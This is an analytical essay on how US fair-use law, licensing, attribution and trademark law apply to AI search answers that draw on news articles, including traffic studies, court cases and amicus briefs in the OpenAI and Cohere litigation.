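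The headline number applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches in the April draft, overviews reduced outside clicks from 64 per 100 searches to 52, about a fifth. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference.

The experiment doesn't separate the harm that copyright counts from other lost traffic. Suppose a newspaper's storm page would have drawn 1,000 visits from searches that now show an overview. A 39.8 per cent reduction would leave 602. Of the 398 missing readers, perhaps 350 wanted the hour of landfall and 48 wanted the reporter's account. Under Leval's passage, the loss of the 350 doesn't count as copyright harm. The loss of the 48 counts only if the overview gave them the reporter's own expression, so the legally relevant loss could be between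 zero and 48 readers. The study also covered clicks to every kind of site, not only news. Agarwal and Sen say that it doesn't establish whether any output is substantially similar to a protected work or whether a use is fair.

One of Agarwal and Sen's results bears on the split, though they report it to address Google's claim that the clicks remaining after an overview were of higher quality. They found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached or in how often they came straight back. If overviews had mainly drawn off people looking for a quick fact, those who still clicked should have stayed longer. The result is some evidence that the lost readers resembled the remaining ones, although a modest difference might not show up in a sample of this size.

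Links inside the summaries recovered little of the traffic, accounting for about 8 per cent of all clicks in the experiment. An earlier Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found something similar in the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 distinct Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits and a source cited in the overview on 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because Pew matched clicks only against the first three cited sources.

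Pew's study was observational, so Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Google may show overviews mostly for questions that people would have settled without clicking. The gap remained after they controlled for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. They also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some pages were probably misclassified. The experiment avoids the selection problem and finds an effect of broadly the same size, which makes Pew's numbers look more trustworthy. In Pew's data, 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview ended the browsing session, against 16 per cent without, but neither study answers the legal question, because a person who stopped may have found a date or read a paraphrased article.

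*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines how Google's overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Because Google introduced overviews for American users in May 2024 but in the European Union only in 2025, the study compares visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and repeats the comparison with French. After May 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and by 4.82 per cent relative to French, an estimated loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

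The effect is much smaller than in the experiment, as expected, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches there. The design also assumes that nothing else drove English readers away in the same months, though Agarwal and Sen note that they cannot fully rule out other causes. For copyright purposes, Wikipedia's loss is almost entirely of the second kind. Its articles are concise and factual, and its licence lets anyone reuse the text, so most of the missing visitors probably wanted a fact and the Foundation lost no sale.

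Other evidence suggests that a service that uses a publisher's work doesn't always take its readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that traffic to other publishers fell when Google News dropped Associated Press stories, and that Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News became unavailable in Spain. A study of Reddit found more comments and more people commenting after AI Overviews arrived, possibly because the overviews cite Reddit so often. But Google News showed headlines that people had to click to learn more, while an AI answer removes much of the reason to click.

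Publishers' own figures tend to be worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for premium publishers, in which the median member's Google referrals fell 10 per cent year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. It also mentions The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell 90 per cent. The survey can't separate the effect of overviews from other changes over that year, and the blog is one extreme case.

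Courts can also weigh the public benefit of the copying, as the Supreme Court did under the fourth factor in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). The experiment doesn't help Google on this point, because participants' final ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information were nearly identical with and without overviews. But it covered only two weeks of desktop searching and did not test uses such as asking ChatGPT to compare fifty sources. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues that a court fails to serve the purposes of fair use if it counts only the gains from AI and not what society loses when its sources of information weaken. Under that argument, the loss of readers who came to a page for facts would count as a public harm instead of a private one. The argument has some force, since somebody has to pay for the reporting, but no court has yet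 used it to avoid the rule that anyone may copy facts.

### What the litigants' own data show

Google is not a defendant in the case before Stein. The closest evidence about ChatGPT comes from Avi Goldfarb, the economist OpenAI hired. He used data on individual people to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites, and found no impact. He had too little individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no impact.

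This is a better design than comparing a newspaper's traffic before and after 2022, because many other things changed in those years. A finding of no effect is also more useful to OpenAI than a finding of lost visits would be to the publishers, because the lost visits might all come from people who only wanted facts. If nobody stopped visiting, nobody stopped because ChatGPT had supplied the reporter's prose. However, the finding is only as strong as the study's ability to detect a small effect, and people who take up ChatGPT may be keener news readers than people who don't. The study also covers ChatGPT as a whole, and most conversations have nothing to do with news, so a heavy loss among the minority who use it to follow the news could disappear in the average.

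The publishers' lack of their own traffic analysis, which OpenAI has criticized, may matter less in New York than it seems. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, the book publishers also had no data of their own, and the library's hired experts found no harm. The Second Circuit still ruled for the publishers because it thought the effect of widespread free copies was evident. But a complete scan is a much clearer substitute for a book than an answer to a question is for a web page, so a judge may be less willing to infer harm from common sense here.

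OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances. The Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its revenues have risen since ChatGPT appeared. PPC Land reports that the Times's digital advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $114.0 million, up 20.7 per cent. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN, grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, but in August 2026 it wrote down its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising fell. None of these figures isolates ChatGPT's effect, because a company can grow while losing customers to a substitute or shrink for unrelated reasons.

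OpenAI's remark that the works in the case are "old news" is weaker for retrieval than for training. Few people would have paid to read the Times articles, because more than 95 per cent of them date from before November 2015. But Browse is meant to find current information, so the articles it fetches are likely to include the ones that still earn money.

The publishers' most relevant figures are not public. Microsoft recorded internally how much less often people clicked through to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results. PPC Land reports that the publishers' brief describes drops for all three groups, with the numbers blacked out. Unlike any academic study, these data cover the product and publishers in the case. But they measure clicks, and they compare Copilot with a search engine whose users may have come with different questions. PPC Land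 also quotes Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that a chatbot's advantage is that it answers a question instead of returning links to look through. Microsoft's position, quoted in MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026), is that there is "no evidence of market substitution for their works".

The publishers also cite the head of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites and sells tools to control crawlers. He said that Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site in 2015, and that by June 2025 Google copied 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI copied 1,500. Cloudflare's published figure for OpenAI in mid-2025 was 1,091, and a dashboard it opened in July 2026 showed from 118 to nearly 50,000 pages per visitor across the crawlers it covered.

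Those ratios are a striking description of the bargain between websites and AI companies, but they are a poor measure of market harm. The number of pages crawled includes pages copied for training rather than for any particular answer, so a company could double the ratio by crawling twice as much without taking any readers from publishers. The count of referrals may also be too low, because visits from mobile apps often carry no record of where the reader came from.

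More direct evidence comes from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, TollBit found that AI search bots drive 95.7 per cent less click-through traffic than traditional Google search, and that chatbots supply a negligible share of visits to news sites. This makes it hard to argue that AI answers promote the articles they cite, as Leval thought Google's book search might promote book sales. But low traffic from ChatGPT does not show how many of its users would otherwise have read the Times, since some use it for unrelated tasks such as planning a dinner.

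### Licence fees

AI companies pay some publishers for permission to use their articles. Publishers also argue that a company that uses an article without paying deprives its publisher of a fee, even if the publisher loses no readers.

Counting an unpaid fee as market harm can be circular. A company owes the fee only if its copying is not fair use, so a court that relies on the unpaid fee to decide that the copying is not fair use has assumed the answer. If unpaid fees counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner, because every defendant in a fair use case has failed to pay for something.

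In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit addressed the problem by counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The journals' market qualified because a clearing house already sold companies licences to photocopy articles. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he thought the reasoning was still circular. Later decisions added a second limit. In *Bill Graham Archives*, a case about Grateful Dead posters, the Second Circuit held that an owner cannot claim fees for a transformative use, even though the publisher had earlier offered to pay for some of the posters.

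Judges disagree on whether lost licence fees count as market harm in AI cases. In the California rulings on training, both judges refused to count them, and Judge Vince Chhabria gave circularity as his reason in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In the Ross case, Judge Bibas thought the possible effect on a market for AI training data was enough. Sag (2026) sides with the California judges in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which he offered the court in October. He argues that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

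The licensing argument is stronger for retrieval than for training because buyers have already paid for this use. In December 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer made a deal with OpenAI that covered summaries of its articles in ChatGPT, including some paywalled ones, with links. The Times' 2025 agreement with Amazon allows summaries and short excerpts of its work in products such as Alexa. In *Meltwater*, Judge Cote counted the AP's lost fees partly because the AP already sold licences to Meltwater's competitors, and a publisher suing over AI search can now make nearly the same argument.

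The scale objection is also somewhat weaker here, because Browse fetches identifiable pages and a company could keep a record and pay for each one. Perplexity has tried something similar. In July 2024 it began sharing advertising revenue with publishers whose work its answers used, and in August 2025 it announced a $42.5 million pool for publishers, tied to a subscription. These schemes show that payment is technically possible, but they are voluntary, the company sets the terms, and a question can lead the software to a small site whose owner has never heard of them.

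A signed licence does not prove what the buyer paid for, which may be access to paywalled text, a fast and reliable feed, or the settlement of a threatened lawsuit. For example, Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, but Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity pay the Wikimedia Foundation for a service that supplies data at higher speed and volume than scraping allows, according to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Sag similarly argues that news licences which grant access or avoid litigation "do not establish a broader market".

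The Axel Springer deal supports both readings, since OpenAI got the right to show summaries and also access to text it could not otherwise have reached. If Stein wanted to know which of these mattered, the negotiating records of deals for freely accessible articles would be better evidence than the existence of the deals. He may never reach that question, because if he decides under the first factor that Browse is transformative, *Bill Graham* would lead him to disregard the fees. If he decides that it is not, the deals would probably be the publishers' best proof of harm, because the publishers could rely on them without having to explain why readers left.

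Even a publisher that wins on this point might not recover what it is losing. Agarwal and Sen say that licence payments can replace some advertising income, but not the subscribers and direct knowledge of readers that publishers gain from visits. They expect large publishers to negotiate reasonable deals and small ones to have little bargaining power. According to PPC Land, the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or around $4,000 each. A ruling for OpenAI would weaken the newspaper's bargaining position in future negotiations over those works.

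### Market dilution

The publishers also rely on a newer theory from *Kadrey*. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had too little evidence, but he wrote that a model trained on books could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied anyone's expression. He thought news might be especially vulnerable. The publishers suing OpenAI calculate from its published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800. They cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees.

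The dilution theory is contested even for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, Judge William Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. In the book authors' case, OpenAI (2026) argues that the law does not recognise dilution as a harm, and several of the outside briefs filed in October also attack the theory. Sag calls dilution a "speculative" collective harm that fits badly with rights belonging to individual authors.

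Dilution fits retrieval less well than it fits training. It describes harm from a model's general ability to write, which the model acquired from millions of works. When Browse fetches a storm report and answers from it, the answer competes with that report, so the ordinary questions about substitution apply. A publisher that relied on dilution here would in effect be asking for compensation whenever an answer made up of unprotected facts proved popular, a result Leval rejected in his Roosevelt example.

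Substitution and market flooding overlap in one case. A site like Prism News could use a search tool to fetch a local paper's story each morning and publish its own version. The paper could then identify the article, the copy and the competing page. If the version kept the reporter's expression, the paper would have a straightforward substitution claim without having to prove that anyone had flooded the market.

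## What naming and linking the source does for a fair-use defence

AI search companies point out that their answers name and link the pages they draw on, but this is not by itself a complete reply to a claim of copyright infringement. Many people think it is, because students and journalists learn that they may use other people's words if they say whose words they are. That rule guards against plagiarism, which means passing off someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Copyright infringement means copying protected expression without permission or a legal excuse such as fair use.

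Plagiarism and copyright infringement can occur separately. Someone who posts the whole hurricane feature on a blog, under the writer's name and with a link to the magazine, has not plagiarised it but has almost certainly infringed its copyright. A student who rewrites the feature's facts in an essay without a footnote has plagiarised it but not infringed its copyright. Universities and editors punish plagiarism, but US copyright law gives a right to be named as author only to the makers of certain works of visual art, such as paintings, and not to reporters.

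The US Copyright Office has long said in its fair-use guidance that acknowledging a source does not replace permission. Publishers take the same view. In AAP, N/MA, and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in a California case about AI training, the association of scientific publishers asks that AI companies train on its members' work only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution", so a company would owe credit in addition to permission and payment.

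Congress has sometimes required credit. For example, Section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets libraries make certain copies, requires those copies to include the copyright notice. Section 107, which covers fair use, does not require credit, so credit matters there mainly through the four factors.

### How courts have weighed credit

Sixto Núñez photographed Joyce Giraud, Miss Puerto Rico Universe 1997, for her modelling portfolio. She was naked or nearly naked in several of the pictures, and people argued publicly about whether that suited a title holder. The newspaper *El Vocero* printed three of the pictures without Núñez's permission. In *Núñez v. Caribbean International News* (2000), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England, held that this was fair use. Under the first factor, the judges counted it as a sign of good faith that the newspaper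 had credited Núñez and obtained the pictures lawfully. They added that crediting an author does not excuse infringement, but failing to do so can count against the copyist.

Crediting Núñez played a small part in the result, and *El Vocero* would very probably have won without it. The judges wrote that "the pictures were the story", so the newspaper could hardly have explained the controversy without them, and a newsprint copy was no replacement for a portfolio photograph.

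Credit mattered much more in *Weissmann v. Freeman* (1989). Heidi Weissmann and Leonard Freeman, specialists in nuclear medicine, had written together for years about scanning the liver and gallbladder. Weissmann revised their material on her own into a syllabus for a review course. Freeman had copies made for a course of his, with her name replaced by his. The trial judge found fair use, partly because Freeman was teaching and not selling anything. The Second Circuit reversed, reasoning that academics earn recognition more than money from their writing, so Freeman had profited from the copying by taking the recognition that belonged to Weissmann.

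If Freeman had not changed the name on the work, he could have presented his copying as ordinary nonprofit teaching. But he might well have lost anyway, because he had copied the whole syllabus for the same kind of audience. An AI search company does something a little similar, though without signing its name to a reporter's work, when an answer repeats the reporter's sentences as its own prose. Users then credit the product for the newspaper's writing.

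In *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), the artist Jeff Koons bought a notecard with Art Rogers's photograph of a couple holding a litter of puppies, tore off the copyright notice, and had an Italian workshop copy the picture as a sculpture. He sold three of the sculptures for a total of $367,000. The Second Circuit said that tearing off the notice suggested bad faith and counted against him, but this was a minor factor in the decision. Koons lost mainly because he had copied nearly everything in the photograph for profit and because the court rejected his parody defence.

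The court's ruling on parody is more relevant to credit than the torn notecard is. Koons said he was satirising a society that mass-produces sentimental images. The judges replied that a parody must comment at least partly on the work it copies, and that its audience must know it draws on another artist's work. The audience may know this because the original is famous or because the parodist acknowledges it. So when the original is little known, crediting it can help give the new work a different purpose.

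### The doubt about good faith

In *Núñez* and the torn-notice passage of *Rogers*, credit mattered only as evidence of good faith, and the Supreme Court has since doubted whether good faith matters at all. In *Harper & Row* (1985), the Court had written that fair use presupposes good faith and fair dealing, and it counted *The Nation*'s knowing use of a stolen manuscript against the magazine. *The Nation* had been open about its source, titling its article "The Ford Memoirs: Behind the Nixon Pardon", but this didn't help its defence. Ford's name was presumably a large part of what made the article worth reading.

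In *Campbell* (1994), 2 Live Crew's album credited Roy Orbison and his co-writer with writing the original song and named its publisher. The group's manager had asked the publisher for permission, offering credit and a fee, and the publisher had refused. The publisher argued that the request proved the group knew it needed permission. The Court rejected this because the group might have wanted only to avoid a lawsuit. In a footnote, the Court cited both the *Harper & Row* passage and Judge Leval's 1990 article, which called good faith irrelevant to fair use, and did not choose between them. The Court mentioned the album's credits but gave them no weight in its analysis.

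*Google v. Oracle* (2021) went a little further. Oracle accused Google of bad faith for copying part of the Java programming language's code into its Android phone software without a licence. The Court said its earlier scepticism about the relevance of bad faith was justified, quoting Leval's remark that "copyright is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". It did not rule out considering good faith in other cases, but said it was not decisive here because the other considerations so strongly favoured Google.

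Two years later, the *Warhol* majority noted that Lynn Goldsmith had received neither a fee nor a source credit for the 2016 magazine cover, though *Vanity Fair* had given her both in 1984. But the Court based its reasoning on the shared purpose of the two pictures, so crediting her would not have changed the outcome.

Judge Stein still has to deal with *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, the 2004 Second Circuit case about critics who published parts of a seminar company's manual, which they got from a former participant who had promised to keep it secret. The majority held that a trial court must consider the user's good or bad faith under the first factor, but ruled for the critics even assuming they had acted in bad faith. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote separately that good faith should play no part. Because *Google v. Oracle* left open whether good faith matters in general, Stein can follow the majority,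 but he would probably give it little weight.

Good faith is at issue in Stein's case. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that Chamber of Progress, one of the groups that filed, sorted the 56 outside briefs under five issues, including good faith. Most of the good-faith argument concerns pirated books. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag says that how OpenAI acquired its training material matters only under the fourth factor. If Stein agreed with Sag that conduct counts only through its effect on the market, crediting a source would count for almost nothing unless it changed what readers bought or visited.

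### Four arguments for attribution

OpenAI mentions its links mainly in support of the first factor, where it tells Stein that Browse "generates an original response with citations to relevant resources". It does not explain what the citations add. A fuller argument would start from *Perfect 10* and the Google Books case, in which judges treated a tool that directs people to information as having a different purpose from the information itself. An AI search answer with links also directs people to its sources, so on this reasoning its purpose differs from the newspaper's.

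Without its prose, an AI search answer would be an ordinary page of search results. Whether the whole answer mainly directs people to sources depends on the question. A user who asks when a hurricane came ashore gets everything they wanted from the prose alone, so directing them to sources is a by-product. For a user who asks which papers have reviewed the new MoMA show, it is the main purpose. In Associated Press v. Meltwater, Meltwater linked its excerpts too, and Judge Cote still found that its clients were paying for the excerpts.

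Under *Warhol*, a company must also justify the copying itself. Directing people to sources can justify the hidden copying that lets the software find and rank a page. It does much less to justify showing a reporter's sentences, because a link needs only a web address and perhaps a headline, and would work just as well beside a summary in new words.

Links also send readers to publishers, and an AI company can argue under the fourth factor that this offsets lost visits. It has to show that people click, that those who do would not have come anyway, and that these gains count against the losses. The evidence on clicks is weak, since users in Pew's study clicked a source cited in a Google overview on 1 per cent of visits. The argument that links bring new readers is stronger for small sites, because someone who asks about a fishing town's flood defences may follow a link to a local paper they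 had never heard of. But the fourth factor concerns the market for each copied work, so a new reader for the local paper does not make up for one that a magazine lost.

Even if links bring a publisher new readers, that may not help the fair-use defence much. In a footnote to *Campbell*, the Supreme Court used Leval's example of a film producer who takes an unknown composer's song without permission, and the film makes the song a hit. The composer is better off, but the copying is still not fair. Copyright owners are entitled to decide whether exposure is worth having. An AI company could still use evidence of new readers for the narrower purpose of rebutting a publisher's claim that AI answers replaced its article. That would help in a close case, because the company has to prove fair use.

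The argument from good faith depends on the unsettled law just described. If good faith counts, a name and a link are some evidence of it, because they rule out the kind of concealment that counted against Koons and Freeman. They are weak evidence, though, because the company's software adds links to every answer, whether or not the copying behind it was fair, and the company has a commercial reason to add them, since people trust answers that have sources. Credit also shows that the company knew whose work it was using. A publisher that has told the crawler to stay away can present its own name in the answer as an admission that OpenAI or Perplexity used the article anyway.

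The last argument is that links let readers check an answer, as footnotes let them check a work of history. Section 107 lists scholarship and research among its examples of fair purposes. Scholars must show where their claims come from, and an AI search answer with links does the same, so the company can claim some of the allowance that courts make for scholars. It could also argue that letting readers check answers is a public benefit under the fourth factor.

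This confuses interpreting a source with citing it. A historian usually quotes a diary to interpret it, and the footnote lets others test the interpretation. Courts protect the quotation because of the interpretation, so even a perfect footnote would not help a historian who merely reprinted the diary. In *Texaco*, the scientists were doing research and knew exactly whose articles they had photocopied, but the company still lost.

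Citations in AI search answers are also less likely to be checked than a historian's footnotes. Few people follow those footnotes, but thousands read the same book, so one sceptical reviewer can expose an error for everybody. An AI search answer usually has one reader, and if that person does not open the link, nobody checks it. Even a reader who opens it may be stopped by a paywall, and some citations in AI answers are wrong.

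Still, I expect this argument to persuade a judge more than the others when the answer contains a short quotation. Some statements are of little use to readers who don't know who made them, such as a critic's verdict that "the exhibition is a failure." Naming the critic makes the quotation more informative, which strengthens the argument under the first factor that the answer serves a different purpose from the source. It also helps under the third factor, because the company can explain why the answer needed the critic's exact words.

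### Adding and removing credit on answers A to D

Credit seldom decides whether a use is fair, as the four answers drawn from the 1,000-word hurricane feature show. In this table, an answer gives "credit" if it names the magazine and the writer, links to the feature, and puts any copied words in quotation marks.

| Answer | With credit | Without credit | Could credit change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
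| A. One fact | No protected wording on the screen | The same | No |
| B. Three sentences in new words | No protected wording on the screen | The same, though a newsroom would call it bad manners | No, unless the sentences follow the feature closely |
| C. A 60-word quotation in a 400-word answer | Probably fair | Doubtful | Yes |
| D. Eight of ten paragraphs | Not fair | Not fair, and worse for the company | No |

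For A and B, a link on the user's screen does not change the hidden copying behind the answer. If B kept the imagery and order of three of the writer's sentences, credit would make the copying look more honest but would not reduce the amount copied.

C is the close case. If the answer compares three accounts of the storm and quotes the feature for one of them, the writer's name and quotation marks let the user compare that witness's account with the other two, and the exact words help the comparison. Without the name and quotation marks, the same 60 words read as the tool's own narration, and the user cannot tell that there are three writers to compare. As with the unknown photograph in *Rogers*, the audience has to know that someone else's work is there.

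The form of the credit matters for the same reason. A small numbered link at the end of a paragraph shows the user that the magazine was a source, but not that these 60 words are the magazine's. Quoting the feature's closing scene might not be fair use even with careful credit.

In D, the credit points the user to an article they have just read. Removing the credit would invite a comparison with Freeman, but the company would already have lost on the amount copied and the effect on the market.

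### The Wikimedia Foundation's middle position

The Wikimedia Foundation, in one of the outside briefs before Stein, treats credit as something an AI company may owe by law. It filed the brief on 29 October 2026 in support of neither side. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted it on 6 November along with 55 others. By Kang's count, 29 of the briefs support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither.

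The Wikimedia Foundation argues that training was likely fair use and that reproducing fetched pages in answers likely is not. It also argues that scraping, the copying of a page from a website, should not count as a "use" under copyright law, according to Rijo (2026) in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

The Wikimedia Foundation agrees with OpenAI about training because it thinks training produces something new and different from the sources, as TecStudio's *Wikimedia entra em ação de IA e copyright com proposta de meio-termo* (2026) explains. But it thinks a company needs a licence when its system retrieves copies of the material to answer a question and gives them to users in a way that displaces readers' engagement with the originals. Wikipedia's volunteers publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone use their text if they credit the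 source and keep any adaptation under the same licence. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026), the Foundation says that services such as ChatGPT reproduce Creative Commons text without necessarily meeting those terms.

The Wikimedia Foundation has reasons to fear a complete victory for either side. Wikipedia's editors use language models to find vandalism and copyright violations, and a narrow version of fair use could limit such tools. But Wikipedia's articles depend on published reporting. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Foundation's warning that "blanket fair use could lead to a more closed web", with fewer secondary sources available. Copyhype quotes the *New York Times* reporter Tiffany Hsu, who writes that chatbots repeat Wikipedia's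 content, often imperfectly, and so pollute the information that Wikipedia later draws on.

The Foundation told Stein in its brief that neither side had explored in depth how retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and readers. Rijo thinks that is open to question, and OpenAI did devote about nine pages of its September motion to Browse. The brief is also advocacy from an outsider and contains no evidence about what ChatGPT's answers look like.

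Together, the Foundation's positions on scraping and retrieval partly help OpenAI. If scraping is not a use, the publishers cannot win just by showing that OpenAI fetched an article. They would have to rely on the excerpt in the model's prompt or the wording in the answer. OpenAI's defence would be stronger for scraping, where it copies the most, than for the answers users see.

The position on retrieval also depends on what "reproducing" covers. If it means repeating a writer's expression, the Foundation's position is strong. But concern for readers' engagement with the originals could extend to answers that only report facts, and Leval declined to count the loss of a reader who wanted only a date. Wikipedia has reason to avoid so broad a rule, because its volunteers also read news articles, restate the facts in new words and add a footnote. The A.V. Club describes the Foundation as opposing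 any use of copyrighted material in retrieval, a broader position than Rijo and TecStudio describe.

### Credit as evidence and credit as a condition

Crediting a source is at most one piece of evidence under section 107, and a court may give it some weight or none. A licence, however, can make credit a condition of using the work, and a company that ignores that condition has no permission.

The Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence covers Wikipedia's text and lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it. People who share the text publicly must credit it, link to the licence, say whether they changed anything, and release any adaptation on the same terms. Wikipedia accepts a link to the article as credit for its authors. But under the licence, these conditions don't apply when an exception to copyright, such as fair use, already allows the use.

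A court therefore has to decide fair use first. If an answer's use of a Wikipedia article is fair, the company can leave out the credit without breaching the licence; otherwise, it must give credit. The Foundation's licence terms can thus bind OpenAI only if Stein finds that retrieval falls outside fair use.

Suppose an AI search answer quotes 60 words from Wikipedia's article on storm surges and 60 words from the magazine feature, and a court finds that neither quotation is fair use. The Wikipedia quotation would still be lawful if the answer linked to the article and included a notice of its licence. Crediting the magazine in any form would not make the other quotation lawful, because the magazine never offered its work under such a licence. Most news publishers don't either, so an AI company that loses on fair use needs a licensing deal with them.

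Breaking a licence term is not always copyright infringement. In *Graham v. James* (1998), the Second Circuit treated a duty to credit a programmer as an ordinary promise, so breaking it could lead to a claim for breach of contract but did not by itself make the copying unlawful. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, reached the opposite result for free model-railway software, because its licence allowed copying only "provided that" users kept the authors' names and other notices. The Creative Commons licence expressly calls its requirements conditions and ends automatically when someone breaks them. It is therefore much closer to the licence in *Jacobsen*, although *Graham* is the decision that binds Stein.

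AI companies would find some of the licence's conditions easy to meet and others hard. Credit is required only when someone shares the text, so the hidden copies of a Wikipedia article need none. A link beside the answer probably meets most of the credit requirement, but AI search answers seldom include the licence's name or a notice that the text was changed. Share-alike is harder to meet because a company that blended Wikipedia's wording with a newspaper's could not release the newspaper's part for everyone to reuse. The company might reply that an answer to one person is not shared with the public, which is open to argument under the licence's definition of sharing.

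Stein is unlikely to decide any of this, because Wikipedia's volunteers own the copyright in what they write, the Foundation is not suing, and the publishers' claims are about their own articles. But if he adopted the Foundation's view of retrieval, the volunteers could use it in a later case.

### Countries where a quotation must name its source

Most of the world's copyright laws follow the Berne Convention, a treaty that the United States joined in 1989. Article 10 allows quotations from published work if they are "compatible with fair practice" and no longer than their purpose justifies. It also requires that "mention shall be made of the source", and of the author's name if it appears there. Even a short quotation therefore needs credit, and credit does not excuse one that is too long. Under Article 10, answer C would need its credit, and answer D would fail even with it.

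Article 10 also mentions quotations from newspaper articles "in the form of press summaries". The phrase comes from the French *revue de presse*, a round-up that quotes several papers on the same subject. An AI answer that quotes three named newspapers on one event rather resembles one, whereas a long paraphrase of a single article does not. American judges do not apply the treaty directly, because Congress gave it effect only through US statutes, so OpenAI and the publishers have to argue under section 107.

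The EU's 2001 copyright directive similarly lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, provided users name the source and author unless that is impossible. In *Pelham* (2019), a case about a two-second music sample, the EU Court of Justice added that someone who quotes must intend to enter into a dialogue with the work. An AI company would have to explain how answers written by software meet that requirement.

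The Court of Justice received its first major chatbot case, *Like Company v. Google*, in April 2025. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a news site about the area around Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the site's article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to the lake, and the publisher sued over the response. The Hungarian court asked four questions, which in substance were:

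- whether showing text partly identical to a press article in a chatbot's answer communicates the article to the public;
- whether training a model on such articles reproduces them;
- if so, whether the EU's exception for text and data mining covers the training;
- whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for the copy when a user's request refers to the article.

None of the questions concerns whether Gemini named the site. Credit could still matter if Google relied on the quotation exception. The EU's special right for press publishers, on which Like Company relies, does not cover hyperlinks or "very short extracts", so a bare link needs no permission. Adding a link to a longer extract does not take that extract outside the right. Anyone relying on the case (C-250/25) should check whether the Court has ruled. A judgment would interpret EU directives and would not bind Stein, but it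 would govern how the same products may use news articles in their answers in Europe.

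## False, missing and removed attribution

US copyright law rarely requires an AI search company to credit a newspaper, but a publisher can sue under trademark law if an answer attributes to it something it never published. The publisher can also sue under section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, if the company deliberately removes a byline or copyright notice.

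### Invented articles under real names

The publishers suing Cohere allege that when retrieval is off and a user asks for a particular article, Cohere's Command models often invent one and present it under the publisher's name. They claim this violates the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Judge McMahon refused to dismiss that claim in the same ruling that let their copying claims proceed.

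A trademark owner has to show that someone used its mark in commerce, without consent, in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. Cohere replied that its customers pay for access to a model, not for particular answers. McMahon thought it enough for now that people saw the publishers' names during Cohere's free online trial, which exists to win paying customers. Cohere also objected that the publishers had not found any confused readers. She answered that the names in the outputs were indistinguishable from the registered marks. The publishers' announced licensing deals with other AI companies also made readers more likely to mistake the invented articles for real ones.

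Cohere's other defence matters more for AI search because it protects ordinary attribution. Trademark law lets anyone use a brand's name to identify the brand's own product, as a garage does when it advertises that it repairs Volvos. This is called nominative fair use, and it is separate from fair use under section 107. Cohere said it named the publishers only to identify the articles users had asked for. McMahon was doubtful because Command had invented the articles, and she agreed with the publishers that the same logic would let a company put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel didn't make. She left the final decision for later. An answer that correctly names the magazine behind a quotation should carry little trademark risk.

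With retrieval on, the model has a real article in its prompt, so it is less likely to invent a whole one, but it can still credit a newspaper with a sentence that isn't in the article. The suits against Perplexity come closer to this problem, because Perplexity answers from a web search. Diab reports that Dow Jones, Britannica and Merriam-Webster allege that Perplexity has damaged their trademarks by crediting invented material to them.

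Small errors may be harder to sue over than invented articles. If an answer says *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a storm made landfall on Tuesday, when the paper reported Monday, the reader is misled about what the *Journal* reported but probably still knows that Perplexity wrote the answer. The publisher has a better claim when the answer presents several invented paragraphs as the *Journal*'s own text.

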